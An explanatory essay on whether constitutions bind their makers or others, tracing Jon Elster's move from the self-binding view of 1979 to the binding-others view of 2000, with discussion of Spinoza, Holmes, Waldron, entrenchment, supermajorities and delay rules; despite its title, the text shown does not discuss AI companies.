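# Do constitutions bind their makers or only others? Jon Elster's change of mind and the pledges of AI companies' founders

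## What it means for a constitution to bind its makers

A constitution is the law that sets up a country's government. It determines who holds power, how they get it and what they may not do with it. In most countries it ranks above ordinary law and is harder to change. Political theorists have long asked who is bound, and by whom, when a text that a few dozen people wrote a century or two ago prevents today's majority from doing what it wants.

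One long-standing answer is that the people have bound themselves. On this view, people know that they will sometimes be angry, frightened or short-sighted, so in a calm moment they put certain decisions out of their own reach. In 1871 John Potter Stockton, a United States senator, called constitutions "the chains with which men bind themselves in their sane moments". *Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell 2025) quotes this line alongside similar ones from later writers. Theorists use the term precommitment for a step someone takes now to make a later choice impossible, harder or less likely. Precommitment is the same as self-binding when the person who takes the step is also the one whose choice it limits.

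The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster did more than anyone to spread this vocabulary, in a 1979 book that came close to treating constitutions as a case of self-binding. Two decades later he had changed his mind. In *Preface and Acknowledgments*, the opening pages of his book *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) wrote that he now thought it closer to the truth to say that people in politics try to bind others.

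### Ulysses, the rowers and the king

The debate takes its standard image from book 12 of the *Odyssey*. The Sirens sing so sweetly that sailors who hear them never get home. In the translation on the classical-texts site Perseids, the enchantress Circe tells Ulysses (Odysseus in Greek) that he must stop his comrades' ears with wax, but that he may have them tie him to the mast if he wants to listen himself.

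In the translation on Perseus, a digital library, Ulysses tells his men what Circe said. He orders them to tie him so firmly that he cannot break away, and to bind him tighter if he begs for release. He cuts up a wheel of wax, softens it in his hands and plugs every man's ears with it. When the song begins, he longs to hear more and signals with a frown for the men to free him. Two of them put stronger bonds on him while the others row on. Once they are out of earshot, the men take the wax from their ears and untie him.

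People who apply the story to politics tend to remember the ropes. SKEMA's *Ulysses Bound to His Mast*, a popular retelling from 2026, credits Elster with a contrast between Odysseus, who binds only himself, and a constitution-making body, which binds later generations. But Elster's own preface points out that Odysseus also put wax in the rowers' ears. On this reading, the story contains both kinds of binding, since the ropes restrain the man who ordered them and the wax restrains his crew, who had heard the plan but never say in Homer that they agree to it. Circe's advice treats the wax as the essential precaution and the ropes as necessary only if Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens sing.

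The ropes and the wax also work differently. In *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the first chapter of the later book, Elster lists ways people restrict their own choices: they remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay access to it, or keep themselves from knowing about it. The ropes remove an option. The wax prevents knowledge, but Ulysses used it on his crew, who had their hands free and could have taken it out at any moment.

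In the seventeenth century, the philosopher Benedict Spinoza applied the story of Ulysses to government. In *Political Treatise*, he argues that a king can live under laws he has no power to repeal, and that nobody disobeys him by upholding them. He treats the fundamental laws of the state as the king's eternal decrees, so a minister who refuses an order that conflicts with them is obeying the king, just as the crew obeyed Ulysses when they would not untie him. Spinoza adds that kings do something similar when they instruct their judges to apply the law without favour to anyone, including the king himself if he orders them to go against it. Kings have reason to do this, he says, because they are men and the Sirens' song often captivates them. He concludes that all law is the king's declared will, but that not everything the king wills is law.

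Elster quotes this passage at the head of the chapter on constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) as an early and explicit comparison between a person's self-binding and a state's. The comparison fits a monarchy unusually well because, unlike in a republic, the same man gives the instruction and is later frustrated by it. But the fit is imperfect even in Spinoza's monarchy. In the same paragraph, he remarks that he knows of no place where people elect a monarch without explicit conditions, and electors impose such conditions on the king. Eternal decrees will also bind the king's heirs, who gave no instructions. A little further on, Spinoza promises to show that no one can undermine these foundations without arousing the indignation of most of an armed multitude, so he does not rest the arrangement on the king's good sense.

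### The constitutional terms

Framers are the people who write and adopt a constitution. James Madison, for example, sat in the convention that drafted the United States Constitution in 1787 and governed under it as president about two decades later.

A constituent assembly is a body that writes a constitution, as Bulgaria's did in 1991. Elster (2015) lists Bulgaria's assembly with five other post-Communist ones and with older ones such as Spain's of 1931. Some constituent assemblies also sit as the ordinary legislature. Members of these mixed assemblies can expect to keep dealing with one another after the constitution takes effect. Elster observes that this can sustain vote trading, since a member who breaks a bargain may suffer for it later. Members can also expect to live under their own rules at once, which a delegate who goes home after the drafting may not.

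Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary law. Canada's general amending formula, which Rothwell quotes, requires resolutions from both houses of the federal parliament and from the legislatures of at least two-thirds of the provinces, which must together hold at least half of the population. Germany goes further and bans amendments to certain articles of its Basic Law. In *Institutional commitments and democracy*, Sánchez-Cuenca (1997) doubts that even this ban is final because, he argues, a legislature could amend Article 79, which contains it.

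Judicial review is the power of courts to set aside laws that conflict with the constitution. Suppose a legislature passes a law that unintentionally keeps one group of citizens from taking part in elections. As Rothwell describes the procedure, that group can go to court, and the court can strike down the offending part of the law. The group does not have to win a majority first, which matters if it is small.

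Binding others, unlike self-binding, means making a rule meant to bind people other than its makers. These are usually successors, who hold power under the rule after its makers have gone, and rivals, who compete with the makers for power.

### Aim, effect and motive

*Ulysses Unbound* summarises the traditional view as holding that the body politic creates a constitution to protect itself against its own predictable tendency to decide unwisely. This summary combines three claims that need separate evidence. The first is about a rule's aim, or whom its makers meant to constrain. The second is about its effect, or whom it actually constrains. The third is about motive, namely that the makers were guarding against their own later weakness.

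Hernán Cortés's sinking of his boats shows how an act meant to bind others can also bind the person who does it. As Sánchez-Cuenca tells it, Cortés wanted to convince his subordinates that there was no way out, because his threats and commands were not enough to keep them from thinking of withdrawal. He took a risk himself, since he had no way out either if things got worse. But fighting on was already what he most wanted to do, so he was not protecting himself from a failure of nerve.

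Sánchez-Cuenca shows the same thing for governments with an invented constitutional rule. He imagines a government that amends the constitution to bar all governments from subsidising public enterprises, because the firms do not believe its threats to stop covering their losses. The government aims to bind itself, and it does so for as long as it stays in office. Its motive is harder to name, since nobody in the cabinet need be impulsive or confused. When a firm is about to close, a rescue will look like the best choice, and the managers know it. Economists call this problem time-inconsistency, meaning that a plan that is best now will stop being best when the time comes to carry it out. Elster counts it among the reasons people have for binding themselves, along with passion and changes of preference, so whether it counts as weakness is partly a matter of definition.

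Suppose instead that a party that dislikes subsidies and has never paid any writes the same ban. It expects to lose the next election to a party that would pay them freely, and it wants to bind its rivals. It wins instead, and a year later a state shipyard fails in the region where most of its own voters live. The party badly wants to subsidize the shipyard, but the ban prevents it. The rule has now bound its makers, although none of them meant it to or wrote it out of distrust of themselves. Someone who looked only at the effect would record a clear case of self-binding, but the party's letters from the year before would show that it meant to bind its rivals.

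The reverse mismatch is also possible. A party that knows its own habit of handing out money before elections might adopt the ban to restrain itself and then lose office. The ban then restrains only the party that replaced it in government.

Sánchez-Cuenca distinguishes committing oneself to a rule from being committed to do what the rule requires. His example is a religious government that forbids shops to open on Sundays and then writes the ban into the constitution, where changing it takes a two-thirds majority and a referendum. The ban itself restrains only shopkeepers. But putting it in the constitution makes it harder for the government to repeal, which the government accepts because the next government will face the same obstacle. In this thin sense, almost every entrenched rule binds its makers, though it restricts them little if they like the rule and expect to go on liking it. Saying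 that framers "bound themselves" is therefore uninformative unless the speaker specifies whether they made the rule hard to change or restricted their own conduct.

Self-binding can be real even when it owes nothing to weakness. Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, treats as traditional the claim that people precommit in a cold moment to forestall what they would decide in a hot one. Holmes (2012), in *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, describes governments that bind themselves for a different reason. They commit to repaying their debts partly because lenders then charge them less interest than they would charge an unbound borrower. In Holmes's phrase, such a government is making a bid to become a Siren itself. Its own rule restrains it, but it adopts the rule to gain an advantage.

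A rule may also constrain nobody. Ulysses had ropes and a crew to tighten them, but it is less obvious what enforces a constitution. *Parchment and Politics*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, raises the question of why a popular president would keep to constitutional limits that stand in the way of what he wants. In SKEMA's retelling, constitutional courts are the crew and their independence is the wax in their ears, so the wax qualifies them for the job rather than restraining them. Sánchez-Cuenca is more sceptical. He argues that rules, unlike physical devices, hold only as long as people expect them to hold. If he is right, the makers' intentions can never settle whether a constitution actually constrains anyone, however clearly they wrote them down.

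### The order of the texts

Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* appeared in 1979, with a revised edition in 1984. Its title essay sets out five criteria for self-binding, mainly for individuals, and applies the idea to politics more briefly. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), Holmes asked why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people alive today. His essay appeared in *Constitutionalism and Democracy*, which Elster edited with Rune Slagstad. A decade later, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron attacked the comparison with Ulysses in the essay *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998) and the book *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* followed in 2000.

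Holmes in 1988 and Waldron in 1998 and 1999 were therefore both answering the idea that a society can bind itself, as Elster's first book and many earlier writers had put it. Neither was answering Elster's 2000 version of the claim that framers mostly bind others, which he had not yet published. Rothwell thinks objections from Waldron and others helped to change Elster's mind. The dates allow this, but Elster's preface of 2000 credits a critical comment by his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip. Holmes returned to the subject after Elster's change of view. In the 2012 chapter, he called the comparison with Ulysses a failure and added that even Elster now acknowledged how little it explained.

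## Elster's 1979 account of self-binding and its use for politics

In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Elster first worked out what it takes for one person to bind himself, and then turned to politics. He thought that philosophers and social scientists had paid almost no attention to people who know they are weak and plan around it. His model was Ulysses. A fully rational man would have listened to the Sirens and sailed past with his hands free, while a man ruled by his desires would have gone to them. Ulysses got the rational man's result by having himself tied to the mast. Elster called this imperfect rationality and described the predicament behind it as "being weak and knowing it", in a passage that Rothwell quotes. *The Odyssey of Jon Elster* (1987), a survey of his work up to then, presents the mast as his standard case of imperfectly rational behaviour.

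A person may bind himself because he expects to be weak or because he expects his preferences to change. Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, illustrates both cases with a Ulysses in a modern suburb who has to walk past a bar called the Sirens on his way home to dinner. He may expect to go in against his better judgement, or he may expect that when he hears his friends singing he will really prefer the bar. According to Verbeek, Elster prescribes the same remedy for both, such as taking a different way home. This is because, for Elster, preferring one thing to another means choosing it when both are on offer, so nobody can choose against the preference he has at that moment. If Ulysses will prefer the bar when he reaches it, he has to act before he gets there.

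### The five criteria

Elster set out five criteria that any definition of self-binding would have to take into account, but he did not offer a formal definition. All five concern how an act now relates to a later decision.

The first concerns intention. A person binds himself when he acts now in order to make himself more likely to take a certain decision later. Rothwell's example is a smoker who wants to quit and so refuses to buy another pack. If she had left her cigarettes at home by mistake, she might smoke just as little that day, but she would not have bound herself.

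Elster's next criterion concerns the feasible set, meaning everything a person is able to do at a given time. An act that changes a person's later feasible set does not count as self-binding if the new set includes every option he would have had without the act. For example, a woman who saves part of her salary so that she can afford more next year delays a pleasure, but she does not bind herself, because next year she will be able to do everything she could have done without saving, and more.

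Verbeek states this criterion more strictly, requiring F′ to be a proper subset of F, so that some options are removed and none are added. The difference matters for penalties. A man who promises a friend fifty pounds if he smokes again has lost the option of smoking without paying, which is enough to meet Elster's criterion. But he has also gained the option of smoking and paying. If that counts as a separate option, F′ is not a subset of F, and his promise fails Verbeek's criterion.

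The act must also set off a causal process in the outside world. In another of Rothwell's examples, a patient tempted to misuse his pills can ask the pharmacist to hand them over a few at a time. If he only resolves to be careful, he has made what Elster calls a decision to decide. Elster thought such resolutions can work but usually achieve little, because someone who has broken the same resolution many times has good reason to expect to break it again.

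Philosophers have disputed this criterion. Scott Shapiro, as Verbeek reports him, argued that a genuine decision is itself a commitment device, since once a person has settled a question the alternative is no longer open to him. Verbeek answers that deciding would then be a complete cure for weakness of will, and no one could sincerely decide to go home and then spend the night drinking. But he is not satisfied with Elster's criterion either, because he thinks a decision gives a person a reason not to reopen the question even when nothing stops him from doing so. By the same reasoning, a parliament that left its constitution alone because it regarded the matter as settled would be committed in Verbeek's sense, though it would have no device of the kind Elster requires.

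Under the fourth criterion, binding oneself now must meet less resistance than the later decision would have met without it. Elster compares this to people's dislike of walking uphill. A chain smoker, for example, might take up a punishing gym routine to build the discipline she needs to quit. Rothwell points out that this is a poor strategy if getting to the gym takes as much willpower as giving up cigarettes.

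Finally, self-binding must be an act of commission rather than omission. Elster required this because people may be content to stay in a situation they would never have chosen to enter. He gave the example of moral education, where the philosopher Gerald Dworkin had suggested that parents should be limited by whether the child will eventually see that they were right. Elster objected that almost any upbringing could produce adults who approve of it, so their approval proves very little. He admitted that the line between commission and omission is hard to draw and that a person can in some sense bind himself by omission, but he did not count such cases as self-binding proper.

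### Ropes, bets and habits

Elster then sorted the available devices by what they change. Rothwell quotes his list, along with his explanations of most of the entries.

| What changes | Device | Elster's illustration or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The options | Make an action physically impossible | Take a long walk in the mountains, away from any cigarettes |
| The options | Change the rewards through a public side bet | Tell friends that you will stop smoking, so that they mock you if you do not |
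| Character | Strengthen willpower in general | Become able to climb a steeper slope |
| Character | Change a particular desire | Make the slope less steep |
| Information | Change one's beliefs | Bring about a new belief, and perhaps forget having done so |
| Information | Avoid certain signals | Keep away from the cues that set off the desire |

For completeness, Elster also listed making private bets with oneself and planning consistently over time, since people do use these methods against weakness of will. But they fail his test because they don't set up a causal process outside the person.

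The ropes belong in the top row of the table, but Elster did not consider that row the most useful. Often an action can't be made impossible, or making it impossible demands such a sacrifice that the person resists the remedy as much as the original task. He thought a general strengthening of the will was usually more than was needed. The most important devices, he thought, were probably public side bets and changes to a particular desire, and in everyday life he recommended combining them. Someone who wants to quit smoking needs to repeat certain actions until they come naturally, but he may lack the willpower for each one. So he tells his friends, and the prospect of their sarcasm keeps him going until not smoking becomes a habit.

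A side bet of this kind leaves the smoker physically free to smoke, but he can no longer do so without comment. Rothwell emphasizes this because critics of constitutional self-binding often suppose that a real commitment must make an action impossible. Elster's preferred devices in 1979 only made the action more unpleasant, which is closer to what most constitutions do to a government that wants to change them.

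### From smokers to electorates

Elster began his discussion of politics with the instability of direct democracy. If citizens vote on every issue, or can recall their representatives whenever they like, he expected policy to change direction often and people to keep reconsidering old plans. He called such a democracy "incontinent, vacillating and inefficient". He considered earlier treatments of the problem, including work by M. I. Finley, a historian of the ancient world, on two Athenian practices. Ostracism was a vote by citizens to send a man into exile, and the *graphe paranomon* was a prosecution of someone who had proposed an unlawful decree.

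Elster then suggested that periodic elections could be interpreted in the same way, as "the electorate's method of binding itself and of protecting itself against its own impulsiveness". Having to wait three or four years for the next election keeps voters from dismissing a government in a week of anger, much as the smoker in the mountains loses some of his craving before he reaches a shop. In *Ulises revisitado*, a later article published in Spanish translation, Elster recalls that the 1979 book also gave independent central banks as an example.

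When election dates are fixed, a government is tempted to put its unpopular measures at the start of the term and its popular ones at the end. Elster took up a remedy from the economist Assar Lindbeck, who had suggested that politicians could bind themselves by holding elections at random intervals. A finance minister who does not know whether the next election is three months or three years away cannot time tax cuts to come just before it. Elster added that the electorate could also use random elections to bind both itself and the politicians.

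That addition changes who is doing the binding. In Lindbeck's suggestion, politicians restrain themselves, whereas in Elster's, voters restrain both themselves and the politicians. So even in the passage where he came closest to calling an institution self-binding, Elster described a rule that also bound people other than its makers.

A few pages later Elster raised a problem about the people who write constitutions. A constituent assembly sets the terms on which later politicians compete, a privilege ordinary legislatures lack. In Rothwell's account, Elster argued that the assembly has this privilege only because its members happened to be there at the founding, and that they have no better claim than anyone else to decide for those who follow.

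This led him to what he called the paradox of democracy. Each generation wants to bind its successors without being bound by its predecessors. No generation can defend both wishes on principle, because any argument that justifies binding its grandchildren would also have justified its grandparents in binding it. Elster resolved the paradox by concluding that later generations have no obligation to feel bound, but "neither do they have any legitimate right to bind their successors".

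### Testing a two-thirds rule

Elster stated his criteria with individuals in mind, so applying them to a constitution requires inference. An example from *Ulises revisitado* is a good test. An assembly votes by simple majority to protect certain property rights against ordinary legislation, and it requires a two-thirds majority in the next legislature to change this protection. Suppose the legislature has 300 seats, so repeal would take 200 votes instead of 151. Suppose also that the assembly fears a budget crisis some years off in which seizing large estates will be very popular.

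As with the ban on subsidies, whether the rule meets the criterion of intention depends on whom its makers meant to bind. If the assembly's members expect to sit in the legislature themselves and fear that they will give in to public pressure, the rule meets the criterion because they are trying to influence their own later decision. Elster also describes a variant in which 51 per cent of the assembly favour property but suspect that they will soon be in the minority. They use their majority while they have it, so that their opponents will need 67 per cent. Here the rule fails the criterion because others will make the later decision.

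The rule more clearly meets the criterion about the feasible set. Without the rule, 151 members could repeal the protection at any time, so the rule removes an option the legislature would otherwise have. Rothwell reads the criterion more strictly, as requiring that the unwanted action itself be unavailable later. On that reading the rule fails, because 200 members can still repeal the protection. But Elster's wording does not seem to require that much. If a smoker can bind himself by giving up the option of smoking without facing sarcasm, a legislature can presumably bind itself by giving up the option of repeal without a two-thirds majority.

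Real amendment rules remove options in other ways. Elster gives two examples in the same article. Norway requires one parliament to propose an amendment and another to adopt it, which removes the option of changing the constitution at once. In Bulgaria, an amendment needs the support of three-quarters of all members in three votes on three different days. If it gets less than that but more than two-thirds, its supporters can bring it back after two to five months and pass it with two-thirds. This prevents a majority from acting in the heat of the moment unless it is very large.

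It is harder to say whether a two-thirds rule sets up a causal process in the external world. The officials who count the votes and the judges who refuse to apply an invalid repeal are outside the legislature, so their role is something like that of the patient's pharmacist. But if the self being bound is the whole society, those officials and judges are part of it. Waldron later raised a related difficulty about devices that work through other people's judgement.

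If the assembly acts while the budget is healthy and nobody is demanding the estates, adopting the rule will be easier than holding out against a crowd later without it. But if it meets in the middle of the crisis, its members will face much the same pressure over the rule as over the seizure itself.

The assembly satisfies the requirement of commission because it votes the rule into force. Sixty years later, all its members are dead and the rule is still there. The new legislature has never voted for the rule or repealed it. By Elster's criterion, this generation has not bound itself, because it has only omitted to remove a constraint that other people created.

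Even if the successors say they have kept the rule because they like it, they might not have chosen it if they had been starting afresh, as Elster's remark about staying in a situation suggests. Their silence is even less informative than that of Elster's well-brought-up child, because repeal requires a two-thirds majority. If 190 of the 300 members now want to repeal the protection, it stays because they are ten votes short. An outsider who took its survival as a sign of consent would be wrong about nearly two-thirds of the chamber.

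Suppose instead that someone proposes repeal and the legislature votes it down. The members have acted, but they have not reduced their later options, because repeal would have needed the same 200 votes the next day anyway. To bind themselves in Elster's sense, they would have to add a constraint or renew one that was about to lapse. Some constitutions have provided for regular review. Pennsylvania's 1776 constitution called for an elected Council of Censors every seven years to examine the constitution and propose any necessary amendments to a special convention. Poland's 1791 constitution provided for an extraordinary constitutional diet every twenty-five years, but it lasted only two years. Such reviews give each generation an occasion to choose, but if the reviewers propose nothing, the old text continues by omission.

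### How far the 1979 claim went

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster said he had earlier come close to claiming both that constitutions are intentional precommitment devices and that societies ought to bind themselves in this way. The passages Rothwell quotes suggest a weaker position. In 1979 Elster wrote that periodic elections "could be interpreted" as a form of self-binding. The suggestion takes up about a paragraph and concerns the timing of elections rather than constitutions as a whole. The general idea was not his own. Friedrich Hayek, for one, had already described a constitution as putting a people's long-term aims above its immediate ones.

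Rothwell concludes that readers applied the passage much more broadly than Elster meant. This reading suits her, since she wants to defend a version of constitutional precommitment against his later criticism, but the quotations mostly support it. They show Elster trying out an interpretation of a few institutions. He did not name any electorate that had adopted periodic elections to control its own impulses, though his criterion of intention would have required one. He later admitted this when he called the passage a mistake.

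The claim that societies ought to bind themselves is harder to find in the 1979 passages, and it is hard to reconcile with Elster's conclusion about generations. If no generation has a legitimate right to bind the next, a society can have a duty to bind itself only if it counts as a single person who lives through all its generations. In *Ulises revisitado*, Elster recalls that he had already noted in the 1979 book that the comparison with Ulysses was only partly valid, and that the idea of a society binding "itself" was open to dispute.

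Rothwell suggests a way to reconcile Elster's conclusions. She compares the founding generation to the parents in his example of moral education, who cannot justify their choices by what the child will later think but still have to choose. A new state likewise needs some rules before anyone can agree on who is entitled to make them. The comparison explains why an assembly might make rules without a right to bind its successors. But it does little to support the idea of self-binding, because the parents are shaping their child's character, not their own.

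## Why Elster withdrew the claim in 2000

Elster's mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, objected to *Ulysses and the Sirens* by saying, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." In the preface to the later book, Elster called this too stark, but he had come to find it more accurate than the idea that constitution-making is essentially self-binding.

Elster's position is weaker than Seip's and harder to refute. Seip wrote "never", so a single assembly that sincerely bound itself would prove him wrong. Elster only compared two generalisations, and one such assembly would not refute his comparison. His claim is also about what people try to do. The party that banned subsidies to hamper its rivals, and then could not rescue its own shipyard, fits Seip's remark even though the ban ended up restraining the party itself.

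Rothwell attributes the change of mind to objections from Waldron and others, but Seip is the more likely source. Elster credits him both in the preface and in *Ulises revisitado*, which covers much of the same ground as the book's chapter on constitutions. Seip died in 1992, six years before Waldron published his essay on precommitment, so the essay could not have influenced his comment. Waldron may still have strengthened doubts Elster already had, since authors rarely thank everyone who influenced them.

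In a passage of the 2000 book that Rothwell quotes, Elster wrote that constitutions "may bind others rather than being acts of self-binding", and then that they may not have the power to bind at all. A reader can accept either claim and reject the other, but if constitutions restrained nobody, they would not restrain other people.

### The majority binds the minority

Elster's first argument for the claim about binding others is that the people who vote for a constitutional rule are often not the people it restricts. A person binds himself only if he restricts his own later choice, so adopting such a rule is often not self-binding.

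The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Elster supports in *Ulises revisitado* with the property rule from the last section. A simple majority adopts that rule, but only two-thirds of the next legislature can repeal it. Even on the day of the vote, he says, the majority binds the minority. We can describe this as the assembly binding itself only if we agree with the Abbé Sieyès, a leading theorist of the French Revolution, that the majority's opinion becomes the general will as soon as the majority has spoken. France's first constituent assembly acted on this view by keeping no record of how many members had voted for or against a motion.

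Where few people have the vote, a majority of the framers may also represent only a minority of the population. If these framers expect the vote to spread, they have a reason to limit what future majorities can do. Framers may also restrict another branch of government, as the French assembly did in 1791 when it barred the king from moving troops near the assembly. That constitution gave the king a veto over laws, but he could not veto the constitution itself.

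Elster remarks in passing that assemblies usually adopt constitutions by simple majority, though most constitutions require more than that for an amendment. In the 300-seat legislature, 151 members could set a hurdle that 200 would later have to clear. Sometimes this is a trick played on opponents, but a sincere self-binder would want the same asymmetry, because he trusts his judgement today more than the judgement he expects to have under pressure. So we can't tell from the rule alone whom its makers meant to bind.

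That limits what the argument proves, and Elster says only that adopting such a rule is "not necessarily" self-binding. He has shown that entrenchment is compatible with binding others, and that the phrase "society bound itself" often obscures the fact that one side won and another lost. He needs evidence about actual framers to show that they mostly aim to bind others.

### Neither an ego nor an id

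A defender of the older view might answer that individuals are divided too. Rothwell, for example, describes wanting to cut her hair and dye it green while knowing she would soon regret it. If a person binds herself when one part of her restrains another, the defender could argue, then a society also binds itself when one part of it restrains another.

Elster replied that the two kinds of division differ. As Rothwell reports it, he thought that one part of a person is in charge and can plan ahead to keep the short-sighted parts in check, whereas no group in a society has an inherent claim to represent the general interest better than any other. Society, he wrote, has "neither an ego nor an id". If self-binding requires a part with the standing to speak for the whole, and a society has no such part, then a society is not binding itself when one group restrains another in the name of the long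 term.

The dispute over the large estates shows why standing matters. The landowners in the assembly may see the tenants' demands as society's passing impulse and their own resistance as its considered judgement. The tenants can say that the owners are driven by greed, and that the country will be glad of land reform in thirty years. Neither side can settle the matter by pointing to its position in the social order. The smoker's case is easier because the same person usually sides with the plan the next morning. In Spinoza's telling, Ulysses thanked his crew afterwards. Tenants whom a two-thirds rule has kept off the land for a generation may never be grateful for it.

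Voters who elect delegates to write a constitution authorise them to act for the country. But voters also elect the later legislature that wants to change the text, and more of them will have taken part if the suffrage has since been extended. Both bodies can therefore claim to act for the country, so being elected does not give the assembly higher standing than the later legislature.

Elster's picture of the individual, in which a far-sighted part runs the rest, is open to doubt, and Rothwell reports it without endorsing it. But rejecting it would not help the older view much, because that would make individual self-binding harder to explain without making self-binding by societies any easier to explain.

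In *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, Holmes sees the comparison's main defect somewhat differently. Before Ulysses gave the order about the mast, he could already make coherent decisions and had a crew that obeyed him. A people founding a state has no equivalent of a captain yet. Elster's objection is that no part of society has more right than the rest to give the order, a problem that persists long after the founding, while Holmes is concerned with how the order could be given and obeyed in the first place.

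### Nothing outside to hold the rope

Elster argues separately that constitutions may not bind at all, because nothing external to a society can hold it to its commitments. By contrast, someone who inherits a large sum and fears that he will squander it can buy a certificate that the bank will refuse to cash for a year, however hard he pleads. Elster allows a partial exception for international institutions with powers of enforcement, such as the International Monetary Fund, but says in *Ulysses Unbound* that even these only make it more costly to break a commitment.

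Even provisions that forbid their own amendment can fail to bind people, who can always act outside the constitution. Charles de Gaulle came close to doing so when he introduced direct election of the French president. The constitution let him amend it by a simple majority in parliament followed by a referendum, or by a three-fifths majority without one. He instead went straight to a referendum, relying on an article that, according to most legal opinion, did not cover constitutional amendments.

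A government can also defeat the purpose of a constitution while following it to the letter. Elster observes that when India's supreme court has struck down laws as unconstitutional, parliament has regularly responded by amending the constitution, and that Austria's parliament has done much the same. He says this respects the constitution but violates constitutionalism, meaning a general disposition to comply with the constitution and with judicial review. In countries with long constitutional traditions, informal conventions may deter politicians from manipulating the text for short-term advantage. But nobody lays these conventions down in advance, and they evolve in ways Elster thinks are poorly understood, so he does not count them as precommitment devices. Framers therefore cannot write into a constitution everything that makes it effective.

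*Parchment and Politics*, by the legal scholar Daryl Levinson, asks what takes the place of Ulysses's ropes in a constitution. Courts are only the start of an answer, because one then has to explain why officials obey them.

Elster's remaining argument concerns emergencies. If framers make a constitution impossible to change, it may become a suicide pact that holds the country to a ruinous rule. So they provide a way out, but a panicking majority that wrongly believes it faces a disaster can use it too. In guarding against the suicide pact, Elster wrote, the constitution "may lose its efficacy as a suicide prevention device".

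Alexis de Tocqueville, who sat on the committee that drafted France's constitution of 1848, already thought it less dangerous to make orderly change easy than to try to make a form of government permanent. In a passage that Elster quotes, he compared the French to lunatics whom one must not tie up, in case the restraint enrages them.

This argument establishes only a trade-off. Requiring three votes on different days may not stop a determined majority, but it will stop one that loses interest by the third day. Whether that counts as binding depends on how much delay or difficulty one demands, and Rothwell also attacks Elster on this point.

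The two claims are more compatible than they first appear. A whole society has no outsider to enforce the limits it sets itself, but its king, cabinet or current majority can be restrained by other people in the society. The French assembly could restrain Louis XVI because it had the support of people who were not under his command. The lack of an external enforcer is therefore a serious obstacle for a society that wants to bind itself, but a much smaller one for a group that wants to bind another group.

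### What survived the retreat

Elster still thought the idea of constitutional precommitment could be useful. In *Ulises revisitado*, he distinguishes three ways of using it. In the functional use, one asks whether a provision in fact restrains some political actors for the better, whoever wrote it and for whatever reason. In the explanatory use, one asks whether the people who voted for the provision did so to restrict their own freedom of action and that of people in the same position later. In the normative use, one asks whether a new restriction would be desirable. One of his examples is whether an oil-rich country like Norway should have to set aside part of its oil revenue for future pensions.

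The distinction let him explain his mistake in 1979. Periodic elections may well have the effect of protecting voters from their own impulses, but he had wrongly inferred that the electorate was binding itself. He now wrote that no electorate had ever done so. If voters lost the power to recall their representatives at will, the explanation surely had more to do with politicians' motives. The mistake embarrassed him because in the 1979 book he had campaigned, among other things, against explaining institutions by their useful effects. He accepted that such effects can help to explain why an institution lasts. People have defended second chambers of parliament, for instance, on grounds that changed over time.

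Some cases met the stricter explanatory test. Hungary's constituent assembly of 1989–90 created a constitutional court with the power to strike down parliamentary legislation, and Elster called this an explicit act of self-binding. He contrasted it with Romania, where the assembly of 1991 made it possible to override the court. He also thought a parliament may bind itself by restricting the executive, if the executive comes from the parliamentary majority. The Czech constituent parliament did this in 1992 when it barred the government from running the central bank.

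These examples depend on who could have been restrained. Evidence of what the members were worried about would make the Hungarian example even stronger, because a party that expects to lose the next election may also want a strong court.

Elster regarded supermajorities and delays as the most important devices of constitutional precommitment, and he thought the reasons for using them were quite different. A supermajority rule can prevent cycles, for example. Suppose three equal blocs in an assembly are choosing among plans A, B and C. The first bloc ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two blocs prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whatever plan is in force, two-thirds of the members would prefer another. Under majority rule, the assembly could keep changing plans forever. If a change needs three-quarters of the votes, the plan in force stays.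 Elster was certain that no one had adopted supermajority rules for this purpose, so the example belongs to the functional use.

Delays can help with passion, since anger and panic tend to fade. They can also help with hyperbolic discounting, which involves no passion. Economists usually assume that people discount the future exponentially, multiplying the value of a benefit *t* years away by *r*<sup>*t*</sup>, where *r* is a number below one. Elster followed psychologists who hold that people discount hyperbolically, multiplying the value by 1/(1 + *kt*), where *k* is a positive constant. A person who discounts hyperbolically gives the present special weight, and his preferences can reverse simply because time passes.

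In an invented example, a parliament can spend an oil fund now, for a benefit of 50, or leave it for a year, for a benefit of 80. With *k* set to 1, waiting is worth 80/2, or 40, so the members want to spend now. If the same choice lay five years ahead, spending would be worth 50/6, about 8.3, and waiting would be worth 80/7, about 11.4, so they would prefer to wait. With exponential discounting and an *r* of one half, they would prefer to spend in both cases, by 50 to 40 today and by about 1.6 to 1.25 from five years away.

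A constitutional delay exploits the reversal. Sweden, for example, requires two successive parliaments to pass an amendment. If the fund has constitutional protection, members who are tempted by the money today can only start a process that would release it years from now, and at that distance they would rather leave it alone. The delay can work even if they are no stronger or wiser than before, but this assumes that they differ only in how they weigh time. If half of them want the money spent on their own region, delay will not change their minds.

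Elster also considered promises that fail because nobody believes them. A firm may want to promise that it will lay off its newest workers first, because job security reduces turnover. But the workers know that in a crisis the firm will want to dismiss whoever is least productive, so they leave more readily, and the firm does worse. Elster proposes that the firm permit or even encourage a union, which can make it keep the promise. The union will also press for higher wages, so the firm has to spend more on wages to make its promise credible.

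A parliament that creates an independent court can gain in the same way, because investors then have more reason to believe its promise not to confiscate property.

### After 2000

*Ulysses Unbound* separates people's reasons for precommitment from the devices they use, and notes that one thing can serve as both. According to the preface, people may precommit themselves against anger, but also to anger in order to get their way. In a 2003 *Texas Law Review* article, Elster returned to the concept's ambiguities and distinguished strategic from non-strategic precommitment.

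Ulysses's ropes are a non-strategic device, since he did not have himself tied up to change how the Sirens sang. The firm that accepts a union acts strategically, because it does so to change what its workers expect and do. The firm's case does not fit neatly into Seip's contrast, because the firm binds itself in order to influence others. Evidence that framers tried to affect other people's behaviour therefore does not by itself show that they were not binding themselves.

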